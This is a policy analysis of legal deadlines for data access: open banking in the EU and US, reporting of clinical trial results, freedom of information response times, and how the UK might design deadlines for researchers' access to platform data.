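An interface can work almost all the time and still be so tedious that customers give up. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national banking supervisors, published an opinion on such obstacles. Some banks made customers type in their account number, prove their identity more often than necessary, or confirm to the bank consent they had already given the app. Others required firms to register separately before connecting.

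In February 2021, 17 months after the technical standards began to apply, the EBA told national supervisors to act against banks that had not removed these obstacles. Supervisors were to set deadlines and, if banks missed them, take measures such as fining them or withdrawing the fallback exemption. Banks' published statistics would not have revealed most of these problems, because a customer who abandons a long form is not recorded as a failed request. Counting how many customers start the process and how many finish it would make these problems easier to detect.

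The EU plans to put a list of prohibited obstacles into law. It is replacing PSD2 with a third directive (PSD3) and a Payment Services Regulation (PSR). The PSR will apply directly in every EU country and, according to PwC Legal, will cover open banking and the conduct of payment firms. According to a summary by Binar, banks will have to run at least one dedicated interface. They will not be allowed to demand extra registration, require manual entry of account identifiers or repeat identity checks unnecessarily. Firms will no longer be able to use screen scraping.

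The European Commission proposed the package in June 2023. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025, according to DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. A few days later, Parliament still had to vote and the texts were not yet law, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The chair of the responsible parliamentary committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting them unchanged.

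Sources differ slightly on when the new rules will apply. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, a news agency report from the day of the Council's vote, gives 18 to 21 months after publication for the regulation. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published*, an earlier law firm note, gives 21 months from entry into force, which comes 20 days after publication, and 27 months for some rules on checking a payee's identity. If the EU published the texts in January 2027, most of the regulation would begin to apply in the second half of 2028. PSD2 and its technical standards remain in force until then.

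A separate proposal, the financial data access regulation, would extend data sharing beyond payment accounts to products such as mortgages, savings, investments and car insurance. The Commission published it with the payment package in June 2023. Data holders would have to share data continuously and in real time when a customer asks, but could charge the firms that receive it. Parliament and the Council did not begin negotiating the final text until 2025. Companies would have two years to prepare after the proposal became law, so it is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

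### The US deadline that disappeared

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires banks to give consumers their account data on request, under rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) must write. Congress set no deadline for those rules, and the bureau did not finish them until October 2024.

The final rule took effect on 17 January 2025, but the CFPB staggered the compliance deadlines from 1 April 2026 to 1 April 2030, mainly by company size. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets had the first deadline, according to the eCFR, the official online collection of federal regulations. Banks with assets of up to $850 million did not have to comply.

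Unlike the EU, the United States chose a numerical standard. The CFPB required an interface to respond properly to at least 99.5% of requests in each calendar month, not counting scheduled downtime. If requests arrived evenly, an interface could fail completely for about three and a half hours in a 30-day month and still meet the standard.

The percentage pools all requests, so it could hide a problem that affects only a few users. If a small app sent 0.3% of a bank's requests and all of them failed, the bank would still meet the 99.5% minimum as long as almost every other request succeeded. However, the rule also required the interface's performance to be "commercially reasonable" overall. Anyone adapting this standard could also require a minimum success rate for each user.

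Banks and their trade associations challenged the rule in a federal court in Kentucky. After the change of administration in January 2025, the CFPB stopped defending it. According to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*, the bureau asked the court in May 2025 to strike down the rule, but on 29 July asked it to pause the case instead. Between the two requests, JPMorgan Chase had begun to discuss charging data aggregators, the intermediaries that connect apps to many banks. American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees* reports that this led the bureau to revise the rule instead of rescinding it.

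In August 2025 the CFPB reopened the rule for comment. On 29 October the court suspended all the compliance dates (CFPB, *Personal financial data rights*), five months before the largest banks were due to comply. The court also barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it.

The bureau then planned to issue an interim rule without the usual public consultation, because it expected to run out of money by the end of the year, according to Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon*. By January 2026 it had dropped that plan in favour of a full consultation. CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite* (2026) reports that credit unions had warned a hurried rewrite would cause confusion.

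No bank had to comply by the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, as Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) confirmed a week later. In August the bureau sent a replacement proposal to the White House, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The review normally takes at most 90 days. The bureau must then publish the proposal, collect comments and write a final rule, so new compliance dates are probably still far off.

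A bank that spent money preparing for April 2026 gained no legal advantage over one that waited. If companies expect the same to happen again, they have a reason to delay preparing for the next deadline. The long period before the first date also left time for a lawsuit and a change of government. A shorter period might have got some interfaces running before the court acted, but it would also have given banks a stronger argument that they could not comply.

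### Who pays, and who is responsible for fraud

Without a binding rule, Americans can still share their bank data through private agreements between companies, or by giving an app their password. More than 100 million do so, according to American Banker's *Consumers urge CFPB to protect data in open banking plan*. The lack of a deadline mainly affects the terms of sharing, including the price.

Banks argue that a secure interface is expensive to run and that the firms profiting from the data should pay part of the cost. JPMorgan now charges aggregators and says the fees pay for protecting customer data. The 2024 rule generally prohibited such fees. Smaller banks also want banks with up to $10 billion in assets to be exempt from building an interface.

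Banks also argue that Section 1033 entitles only consumers to the data, not commercial intermediaries. But the Dodd-Frank Act defines "consumer" to include an agent, trustee or representative acting for an individual. The dispute is over whether an app with a customer's permission is her representative, or whether that word requires a closer relationship, such as a trustee's. The CFPB asked for comments on this question in 2025.

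Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, replies that people should never have to pay for their own financial information. When a bank charges an aggregator a fee, the customer may still pay it indirectly through the price of the app, or lose a free app whose developer cannot afford it. A bank could also set the fee high enough to keep a competitor out. Researchers faced a similar problem when X charged thousands of dollars a month for data.

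PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* mentions a possible compromise in which banks could charge only for requests above a free allowance. This seems fair if much of the cost comes from apps refreshing data that nobody is looking at. The EU standards address the same problem by limiting an app to four requests a day when the customer is not using it, unless the bank agrees to more.

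Marchand (2026) argues in *Your bank data are being stolen* that the US rule raised the risk of identity theft by forcing banks to share data with aggregators. The general concern is reasonable, because each additional company that stores a customer's records gives hackers another target. But the rule had not yet forced any bank to share data when the article appeared in July 2026, because no compliance date had taken effect. Any thefts by then came from existing arrangements, including the password sharing that a permanent connection is meant to replace.

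The Consumer Bankers Association (2024), which represents banks, wanted the CFPB to ban screen scraping of any data available through an interface. It also wanted the bureau, not banks, to supervise the firms that receive the data. The banks' argument about liability is stronger than their general warning about fraud. US law generally requires a bank to refund a customer for an unauthorised electronic transfer, even if a thief obtained her details from another company. The bank can try to recover the money from that company, but a small app developer may not have enough to repay it.

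PSD2 is clearer about liability for payments that an outside firm starts. The bank must refund the customer at once, even if the bank and the firm still disagree about who was responsible. If the firm was at fault, it must compensate the bank.

The 2024 US rule did not settle how companies should divide such losses. It let a bank refuse to connect a firm that posed a specific security risk, provided the bank applied the same standard to everyone. This protects customers from careless firms, but a data user could still have to wait for a bank's decision before making its first request.

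## How often legal deadlines for disclosure are met

Laws on access to platform and health data are too new for anyone to say how often companies and authorities will meet their deadlines. Two other kinds of disclosure law have a longer record. The United States requires many sponsors of clinical trials to publish their results within a year, and freedom of information laws give public bodies a few weeks to answer requests for documents.

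### Clinical trial results in the United States

A company whose drug performs badly in a trial has a reason to withhold the results, and if many companies do so, doctors see mainly the successes. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 therefore requires sponsors to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The results are due within one year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome, unless the sponsor gets an extension for good cause. The law covers most later-stage trials of products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not the earliest safety trials.

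Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. Sponsors who break them risk fines of $10,000 a day, according to a Reuters report by Steenhuysen. The FDA usually first sends a warning, called a pre-notice, and waits about 30 days before reviewing the trial again. If it finds a violation, it issues a formal notice of noncompliance, and the sponsor has another 30 days to correct the problem before the FDA can seek a fine.

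DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) made the first full assessment of compliance with these rules in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*. They downloaded the registry's records every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of these trials. InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished* puts the share at 64% when late reports are included. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

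Universities, hospitals and governments were far more likely than companies to break the disclosure rules for clinical trials, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to report on time (Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study shows more than half of United States clinical trials fail to* (2020)). The FDA had not issued any fines or formal notices by then.

DeVito and colleagues thought that the lack of enforcement probably explained the poor compliance. This is plausible, but their study could not test it because there was no comparison group of sponsors facing strict enforcement. The lack of fines also does not explain why companies did so much better than universities, since neither had been fined.

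### Compliance and enforcement since 2020

More results are available now, although estimates differ. An internal analysis that the FDA (2026) published in the spring found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to be covered and overdue. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, cites an independent tracker's estimate of 21.5%. Both figures are lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found.

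These figures do not show that sponsors have become more punctual. They count a result posted three years late as reported, and sponsors have had much longer to report a trial that finished in 2018 than one that finished last year. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that results took more than a year to appear on average. A few very late reports can raise an average, but these were studies of approved drugs, whose results sponsors had less reason to hide.

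The FDA has rarely used its powers. The table combines the FDA's figures with a count of pre-notices from April 2026 in FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.

| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Pre-notices since 2013 | 232 |
| Formal notices from 2021 to July 2026 | 8 |
| Fines listed against those eight sponsors | 0 |
| Companies and researchers sent a reminder on 30 March 2026 | More than 2,200, about more than 3,000 trials |

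The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page gives dates for both the notice and a later response letter in six of the eight cases. In those six, the letter came 108 to 304 days after the notice. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026.

Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, asked the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them. The FDA (2024) refused to commit to a number and explained why it has held back on enforcement. No software can reliably tell which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential documents by hand, which takes time away from other inspections. To impose a fine, the agency must gather evidence, choose witnesses and prove the violation. The sponsor can ask for a hearing before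 an administrative judge, then appeal to a departmental board and finally to a federal court.

The FDA also argued that its letters work. By December 2023 it had issued five formal notices and resolved all five cases. It said that its more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few violations, but the inspected sponsors may not be typical. And it sent fewer than 20 pre-notices a year, so most sponsors with missing results could expect no letter.

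In March 2026 the FDA tried to cover more trials with less work by sending reminders. It searched the registry for trials that were probably overdue, emailed the people responsible and left them to work out whether the law applied, instead of checking each trial itself. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects hundreds of missing results to follow and says that similar reminders have been highly effective in Europe. Christopher Morten, the law professor who led the petition, worries that the effort may be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wants the FDA to start fining people.

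TranspariMED plans to request the list of sponsors that received the FDA's reminder and count how many have since reported. The count will be useful, but it will include some sponsors that would have reported anyway. If the FDA had first emailed a randomly chosen half of the sponsors, comparing the two halves would have shown the reminder's effect. An authority that enforces any new deadline could stagger its reminders this way at almost no extra cost.

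### Naming those who miss the deadline

The European Commission required sponsors to report results within 12 months of a trial's completion. Publishing the names of late sponsors is cheaper than fining them. *How to Get All Trials Reported* (Goldacre, 2015) argued for public audits and individual accountability, and Goldacre's group later built them. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,274 European trials, ranked the sponsors and introduced an online tool for continuing checks.

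Eight years later, according to Pkhakadze (2026) in *Key Finding*, sponsors were still posting only 48% of results within the EU's legal time limit, and the European Medicines Agency was introducing new enforcement measures. Public rankings have therefore not made on-time reporting normal in Europe, though they may have helped, since nobody knows what the figure would have been without them.

Publicity probably works best on institutions that care about their reputation and can easily fix the problem. University medical centres might be like this. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* describes a website that shows how each centre performs on seven practices, including posting results. A small company that has run out of money has less to lose, and the FDA has closed some cases because the company responsible no longer existed.

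Reporting can be much worse where the law does not apply. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that by October 2020, the universities had posted no summary results on the US registry for almost 90% of their trials that had finished more than 395 days earlier. US law covered only four of those trials. The gap between this reporting rate of roughly 10% and the 64% in the study by DeVito and colleagues suggests that even a weakly enforced duty matters, but it exaggerates the effect because the UK universities could have published results elsewhere.

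Trial results missing from a registry may still be public elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Summary results were in the registry for 46% of the trials, while 69% had a journal article. Within five years, researchers had made results public in some form for 81% of the trials. Academics may care more about a publication that helps their careers than about a registry form. They also have little to gain from writing up a treatment that failed.

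Companies do better when the FDA requires a particular study, as it often does when it approves a drug. RAPS's *Study*, a report from a professional association for regulatory staff, says that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined and had published the vast majority of the results. The figures do not show how many were on time. In these cases, the FDA knows exactly which company owes which study, and the company needs to stay on good terms with the agency that regulates its product.

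### Freedom of information in the United States

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives federal agencies 20 working days to answer a request, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) reports how many requests have passed the legal limit, but not the overall share answered on time. The table shows how this backlog has grown, with requests per employee calculated from the department's totals.

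| | Fiscal year 2015 | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 713,168 | 1,501,432 | 1,707,197 |
| Full-time FOIA staff | 4,122 | 5,628 | 4,823 |
| Requests processed per employee | 187 | 266 | 339 |
| Overdue requests at the end of the year | 102,828 | 267,056 | 339,671 |
| Average days to answer a simple request | 23 | 44 | 49 |

Agencies handled more than twice as many requests in 2025 as in 2015 but still fell further behind. Complex requests, which may require searches in several places, took longer. In 2025, agencies answered 75% of them within 100 days and 23% within 20 days, down from 27% within 20 days in 2024.

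People with an urgent need can ask for faster treatment, and the agency must decide within ten calendar days whether to grant it. Agencies met this deadline in 91% of cases, yet the average decision took 25 days. If that average covers all requests equally, the late decisions must have taken at least about six months on average. A law that limited only the percentage of late decisions would still permit such long delays, and one that limited only the average time could still permit many late decisions.

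Agencies may answer on time without providing anything useful. In 2025, they fully granted 9.5% of the requests they processed, released part of the records in another 38%, and found no records in 30%. The share of full grants had fallen from 16% to 12% the year before, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*. Outright refusals under the law's exemptions made up 3%, but many partial releases may have omitted what the requester most wanted. Privacy accounted for about 61% of the exemptions agencies cited.

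### Freedom of information in the United Kingdom

UK public bodies also have 20 working days to answer a freedom of information request. The Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) covers 39 central government bodies, which answered 89% of requests in time between January and March 2026, up from 76% a year earlier. The 89% includes requests for which the body lawfully extended the deadline, for example to weigh the public interest in disclosure, so the share answered within 20 working days was probably lower.

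Of the requests they could decide, bodies granted 37% in full and refused 32% in full, up from 28% each a year earlier. Because full disclosure rose more than refusal, these figures do not support the concern that a stricter approach to deadlines could encourage officials to refuse difficult requests instead of answering them late. Cost was the reason for 29% of full or partial refusals. UK law lets a body refuse a request if answering it would cost more than a set limit, which keeps the largest requests from delaying others but leaves the people who made them without an answer.

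Most of the apparent improvement came from one institution. The National Archives took over millions of military service records from the Ministry of Defence, and requests for them overwhelmed its staff. In early 2025 it received more than a third of all the requests in the statistics and answered only 49% of its requests in time. By early 2026 it answered 95% in time. The other bodies together answered roughly 91% in time in early 2025 and 87% in early 2026, so their punctuality probably fell while the national figure rose.

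Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, reports that requests to government departments rose by 21% in 2025, to 46,545, and suspects that AI was one cause because it makes requests easier to write. Researchers could use the same tools to apply for platform data, so an authority should not base its staffing on the current number of applicants.

New Zealand has done better despite a rising workload. Its Public Service Commission (2026) reports that 101 agencies answered 98.4% of requests on time in the first half of 2026, when they completed more requests than in any other period since reporting began in 2016. The country publishes figures on delays, extensions and refusals, which may encourage agencies to answer on time. Or it may find these figures easy to publish because its agencies are punctual.

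### What happened after regulators stepped in

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, issued a formal recommendation to the National Archives after years of poor performance, according to the archives' *Freedom of Information performance and steps for improvement*. The archives adopted an action plan that included weekend work, a better case-tracking system and an increase in the specialised team from 18 to 38 people.

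| Share answered in time | January to March 2025 | April to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military service records | 42% | 99% |
| Other archival records | 94% | 93% |
| All requests | 49% | 98% |

The number of requests barely changed between the two quarters, so lower demand cannot explain the improvement. The other archival records offer a rough comparison, since a different team handled them and its punctuality stayed almost the same. Something the archives did for the military records therefore probably caused the change. The new staff and the better procedures came together, so their effects cannot be separated using these figures.

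The regulator's recommendation did not work quickly. The plan already included weekend work in the winter of 2022–23, but performance did not recover until about two years later. The recommendation may have helped managers get money for more staff, but responses to requests were still late until those staff were in place.

Bristol City Council improved more gradually. It answered 71% of requests on time in April to June 2025, according to its *Freedom of information compliance statistics 2025 to 2026*. In August it lost an appeal over its backlog of information requests. Its rate was 72% that summer, about 77% in the last quarter and 91% in April to June 2026 (*Freedom of information compliance statistics 2026 to 2027*). The timing fits the idea that legal pressure helped, but the council may have had other reasons to improve. Pressure can also take a long time to work. Figures reported in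 October 2025 showed that a city council's punctuality had barely changed since it received an enforcement notice in 2024.

### Fines, staff and difficult requests

Three common explanations for missed deadlines are that nobody expects a penalty, that too few people handle requests, and that the requests are difficult or disputed. Evidence supports each explanation in some places.

The record on clinical trials fits the first explanation best. Sponsors already have the results and get a year to post them. A fine of $10,000 a day would soon cost far more than filling in the form, but the FDA has issued only a handful of formal notices and had fined nobody by July 2026. Sponsors still report most trials eventually, so many must have other reasons to comply, such as professional habit or the need for good relations with the regulator. Because there have been no fines, the record cannot show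 how much a credible threat of one would increase reporting.

Staffing affects whether agencies answer freedom of information requests on time. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from OGIS, the US office that mediates FOIA disputes, compared staff and backlogs of overdue requests at 25 agencies. Total staff fell by 16% in a year, while overdue requests rose by 27%. Backlogs grew at 19 of the 20 agencies that lost staff and shrank at three of the four that gained staff. The Small Business Administration increased its staff by half and cut its backlog by 73%, while the Department of Education lost more than half of its staff and its backlog grew by 84%.

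This is still a correlation, and some agencies don't fit it. The Treasury lost 39% of its staff and its backlog did not grow, while the Department of Defense lost only 1% and its backlog grew by 42%. Across the government, staff increased by 14% in 2024, but the backlog still grew by a third because requests rose faster. The cuts in 2025 also came with other disruption. Shaw (2026), in *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?*, describes emails that bounced and request websites that did not work, after more than 600 information specialists had resigned or been fired since the start of the second Trump administration.

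More staff may not be enough to prevent delays if their tools are poor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information*, Michele Kimball blames delays on agencies' weak internal systems and outdated technology, as well as on large, repetitive requests. Agencies processed 27% more requests per employee in 2025 than in 2024, but that could reflect better technology, easier requests or faster, less careful reviews.

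The difficulty of requests explains some of the remaining delay. US agencies answer fewer than a quarter of complex requests within 20 days. But simple requests still take 49 days on average, so difficulty cannot be the whole reason. At the National Archives, the share of military records requests answered on time more than doubled, even though the type of work did not change.

Disputes over who must comply also cause delays. The FDA spends much of its effort deciding whether the law covers a trial, which is also why its estimate of missing results differs from the independent tracker's by eight percentage points. A simpler legal test would let the FDA identify violations automatically and spend its time on sponsors who ignore its letters, though it would not make sponsors more willing to report.

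### How far this applies to platform and AI access

A clinical trial sponsor has an easier task than a platform that must supply data to a researcher. The sponsor knows its deadline a year ahead, already holds the results and reports them on a standard form without having to check who will read them. A platform may have to extract new data, remove or protect personal information and explain the records to a researcher who could use them to criticise it. If only 41% of trial sponsors reported on time without a realistic threat of a fine, a legislator should not expect better from platforms that also face no such threat.

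Freedom of information requests are in some ways closer to platform access than trial reporting is. Officials must find specific records and remove private details for someone who is waiting and can complain or appeal, whereas nobody may notice a missing trial result. But a platform might lose money by answering, a risk most public bodies don't face. A platform can also usually afford to hire more staff, while a public archive can do so only if its budget allows.

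Enforcement should be easier against platforms than against trial sponsors. The FDA has to monitor thousands of sponsors, while the EU has designated only a few dozen services. The reasoned requests that order platforms to share non-public data also specify the company, the data and the date, so the authority does not have to work out whether the duty applies. In this respect, they are more like the FDA's requirements for specific studies when it approves a drug than like the general duty to report trials. Unlike the FDA, the European Commission has shown that it will impose a fine, although it was slow to fine X.

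Extra staff may be less useful to the authorities that vet researchers than they were to the National Archives, whose team received thousands of similar requests each quarter. Applications for platform data differ in subject, privacy risk and legal basis, and new employees need time to learn to judge them. Findata's progress in Finland suggests that a specialised authority can still become much faster as it gains experience.

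## Choosing the parts of an access deadline

The United Kingdom has a legal power to create a researcher access scheme but has not yet written the rules. Its drafters face the same choices that lawmakers faced for platform, health and financial data, and can already see how some of those lawmakers' decisions turned out.

### The United Kingdom's unused power

Section 154A of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the government require online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the section, which has been fully in force since August 2025. Regulations under it may cover applications, "researcher access notices" to companies, the form in which companies provide data, fees, penalties and appeals. The section sets no time limits, but the government could include them in the regulations, both for companies and for whoever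 decides on applications, which could be the communications regulator Ofcom or a new body.

The regulations may set different rules for different services, researchers and kinds of information, so monthly totals could have a shorter deadline than individual viewing histories. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first regulations, but later ones stand unless one House annuls them, so ministers could start with cautious limits and tighten them later with less work in Parliament. The regulations can't require companies to break data protection law or disclose legally privileged material. The section has no similar exception for trade secrets, so ministers will have to decide in the regulations how to protect them.

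The government has no deadline for using this power. It can create a framework "if it chooses to do so", according to Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services*. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked when ministers would publish the results of their consultation and present regulations to Parliament. The government replied that it had not yet published a consultation and would give an update "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026).

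A taskforce funded by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, has pressed for faster progress. In June, Orben, Dommett and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms*, complained that the government still had no published plan almost a year after Ofcom had set out its options. They asked for a formal request procedure in line with the DSA. The taskforce's final report, published on 9 September, recommends three routes that would work alongside each other. According to Boutopoulou, its lead author, they would develop at different speeds:

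- Researchers would get clearer guidance on scraping public data, and later a "safe harbor" in law to protect them.
- Users would find it easier to donate their own data to a study.
- An independent intermediary, created by law, would vet researchers and arrange secure access to data that the other routes can't reach.

The government has set short deadlines for technology companies on other subjects. In June 2026 it gave the industry three months to explain how phones and tablets would stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. On 8 September the minister responsible, Lisa Nandy, told the House of Commons that Apple's and Google's proposals were inadequate and promised legislation (Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026)). Her opening statement did not mention researcher access. The next day, Nandy and Reynolds (2026) confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Nandy's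 department had taken over online harms policy from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The officials who had been designing the framework may have moved with it, but a change of department is a common cause of delay.

### Four procedures side by side

The table compares the DSA's two routes with the EU's rules on health records and payment accounts.

| Choice | DSA, non-public data | DSA, public data | Health records | Payment accounts |
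|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the clock starts | When the researcher applies | No fixed clock | When the application is complete | With each request, once the customer consents |
| Limit for the authority | 80 working days to decide | No authority decides | 3 months to decide, then 2 months to prepare the data | No decision on each request |
| Limit for the data holder | A "reasonable" date in each order | "Without undue delay" | 3 months | As fast as the bank's own online service |
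| Extensions | No maximum for the authority's decision | No fixed period to extend | Up to 3 months each for the decision and the data holder, no maximum for preparing the data | None for a single request |
| If nobody answers | No automatic result | No automatic result | No automatic result | After five failed requests, the firm can generally use the bank's customer website |
| What counts as delivery | Access on the terms of the order, with documentation | Access to public data, in real time where possible | Data available in a secure processing environment | Data reach the authorised firm |
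| Who can start a penalty | European Commission | European Commission | Health data access body | National supervisor |

Only the payment rules let the user act immediately when the data holder fails to respond. They can do this because supervisors have already vetted the firm and the customer has agreed to share the data. An unvetted researcher asking for other people's records cannot expect the same treatment.

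### When the clock starts

If the deadline runs from submission, the researcher knows from the first day when to expect an answer. The authority bears the risk of a poor application and may protect itself by extending the deadline or refusing. One sign of this would be a cluster of refusals just before the deadline for missing documents that the authority could have requested in the first week. For example, the Dutch team seeking TikTok data waited 114 days to learn, among other things, that some of its documents were in the wrong language.

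Starting the clock when the file is complete is fairer to the authority, but it lets the authority influence its own start date. Suppose a researcher applies on 1 March, and the authority asks for one document in April and another in May. She completes the file on 15 May and gets a decision on 15 August. The authority can report a decision time of three months, although she waited five and a half. The authority should therefore have to publish both the submission date and the date the clock started, because a growing gap between them would reveal this problem.

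The definition of a "complete" application also matters, because if researchers must name every field in a company's database, some will never be able to trigger the deadline. *Seeing in the dark* argues that past refusals have left researchers with limited knowledge of social media's effects, and therefore of exactly which data they need. It would be better to let them describe the information they need and why, then require the company to help identify the right fields. The drawback is that an authority can't easily judge whether a vague request is proportionate.

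A compromise would give the authority ten working days to list everything missing from an application. If it sent no list, the time limit would run from the date of submission. If it sent one, the time limit would start when the researcher supplied the listed items, and later questions would not stop it. The authority could still refuse an application that turned out to be unsafe, but it could no longer gain time by asking for documents one at a time.

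### Limits for the authority and for the company

An authority can meet a decision deadline by refusing an application, which is often quicker than approving it. To approve, the authority must check every condition and write an order that will survive a challenge in court, but it can refuse over a single unmet condition. British freedom of information figures don't suggest that faster answers led to more refusals overall, but an authority that is badly short of staff will still be tempted to refuse quickly.

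A company can't meet a delivery deadline by refusing. Once the authority has approved the request, the company must either hand over data or get the order changed. The deadline also gives the researcher a date on which to complain about a particular company.

The law therefore needs a limit for each of them. A single limit on the whole period from application to data would be easier for researchers to understand, but the authority and the company could blame each other for missing it. A drafter could set separate limits and require the authority to publish the total.

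Companies object to short limits. Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, a post on a technology industry blog, calls it unrealistic to expect companies to respond to difficult requests within 15 days, as in the EU, and warns that rushing would cause mistakes. The post is probably referring to the 15 days the DSA gives companies to request a change to an order, since the DSA has no 15-day limit for delivering data. Even so, 15 days is tight for a company that must find out whether it has the data, whether it can extract them and what could go wrong. The post also suggests starting with defined, aggregated datasets, which companies could supply quickly with little risk to privacy. A drafter could therefore allow perhaps 15 days for a standard dataset and 60 for a new one.

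The British rules could also cover many more companies than the DSA's research provisions, because the Online Safety Act applies to small services too. A small forum might need weeks to do what a large platform's data team could do in a day. The regulations could give small services more time or exempt them unless they pose a serious risk.

Large companies should have to prove that a request is too much work. Meta, X and TikTok recently lost a court challenge to Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation. The court ruled that they had not shown that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. A court may be less willing to accept the same burden when the request comes from a researcher instead of a regulator, but it could ask for the same kind of proof.

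The drafter must also decide whether an objection pauses the company's deadline. If it does, a company can delay access with a weak objection, but otherwise the company may have to disclose a trade secret before anyone has ruled on the objection. The law could pause the deadline only for the disputed data, require the company to deliver the rest on time, and give the authority a short deadline to rule.

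### How far an extension can go

Some applications need longer, such as a study that combines sensitive data from several companies. An extension with no maximum lets the authority handle these cases carefully, but it can also turn the deadline into a mere target. Routine extensions are a warning sign. If an authority extends eight applications in ten, either the ordinary period is too short or the authority lacks staff.

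A maximum gives the researcher a final date, but an authority that runs out of time may refuse a difficult application or approve one it has not properly checked. A drafter could allow one extension of 40 working days, with written reasons, and any further extension only if the applicant agrees. If the initial period were 80 working days, the normal maximum would be 24 weeks. An applicant who expected a good result would probably agree to wait a little longer, and one studying an approaching election could insist on an answer.

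The law should also specify whether a heavy workload justifies an extension, as it does under the EU's health regulation. If such extensions are allowed, the authority can stay within the law for years while its backlog grows. Without them, the authority will sometimes break the law because the government gave it too little money. That is unfair to its staff, but it makes the shortage visible to the people who set the budget.

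### When the authority does not answer

The law can treat silence as a refusal, as an approval or as nothing at all.

When silence has no legal effect, as in the DSA and the health regulation, the researcher keeps waiting and has no decision to challenge. The number of overdue applications will show the problem only if the authority publishes it.

Treating silence as a refusal gives the researcher something to appeal against. It works best if the appeal body can decide on the application itself. If a court can only send the case back to the same authority, the researcher may spend months on the appeal and then have to wait for that authority again. An authority that expects few appeals could also use silence as an easy way to refuse.

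If applications are approved automatically when the authority misses the deadline, researchers no longer suffer for its delay. The European Commission's first proposal for health data included such a rule, but the final law doesn't. A researcher could get access to private records although nobody has checked her security plan. The authority may also refuse every application it hasn't finished reviewing by the last day to prevent automatic approval, so anyone monitoring the scheme should look for a jump in refusals during the final week.

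Automatic approval also wouldn't be enough under a procedure like the DSA's, because without an order from the authority the company wouldn't know what to deliver, when or how. The law would have to treat the application as the order, so the application form would need to ask for these details.

Automatic approval is easiest to defend for data that could do little harm, such as totals covering thousands of users, or for adding a colleague from the same university to an approved project. For records about individual users, the law could transfer an overdue application to a tribunal or a second authority with its own time limit. This would keep the safety check, but the second body would also need staff who understand the subject.

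The case for treating silence as approval is stronger when a company rather than an authority decides, because the company has a reason not to answer. The law could let a researcher scrape public data if the company had not replied within, say, 20 days, similar to the fallback in the payment rules. In Britain, this would depend on the legal protection that the taskforce recommends, because Dommett, in the June report by Orben and colleagues, describes scraping as a legal grey area in which platforms can sue researchers and their institutions. A researcher who used the fallback would still have to obey data protection law.

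### What counts as delivery

The simplest rule is that delivery takes place when the company notifies the authority that it has given access. The date is then easy to prove, but the company can meet its deadline with an empty folder or a table that nobody can interpret. If the rule were failing, a high share of deliveries would be on time, but there would also be many complaints and abandoned projects.

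Orben and colleagues want the law to require complete, well-structured data, with consistent definitions of each variable and enough context for researchers to interpret them. A drafter could turn this into a test with three conditions:

- The researcher can open and analyse the data with the tools that the order allows.
- The data cover all the dates and fields in the order, or the company has explained each gap.
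- The documentation explains what each field means and how the company collected it.

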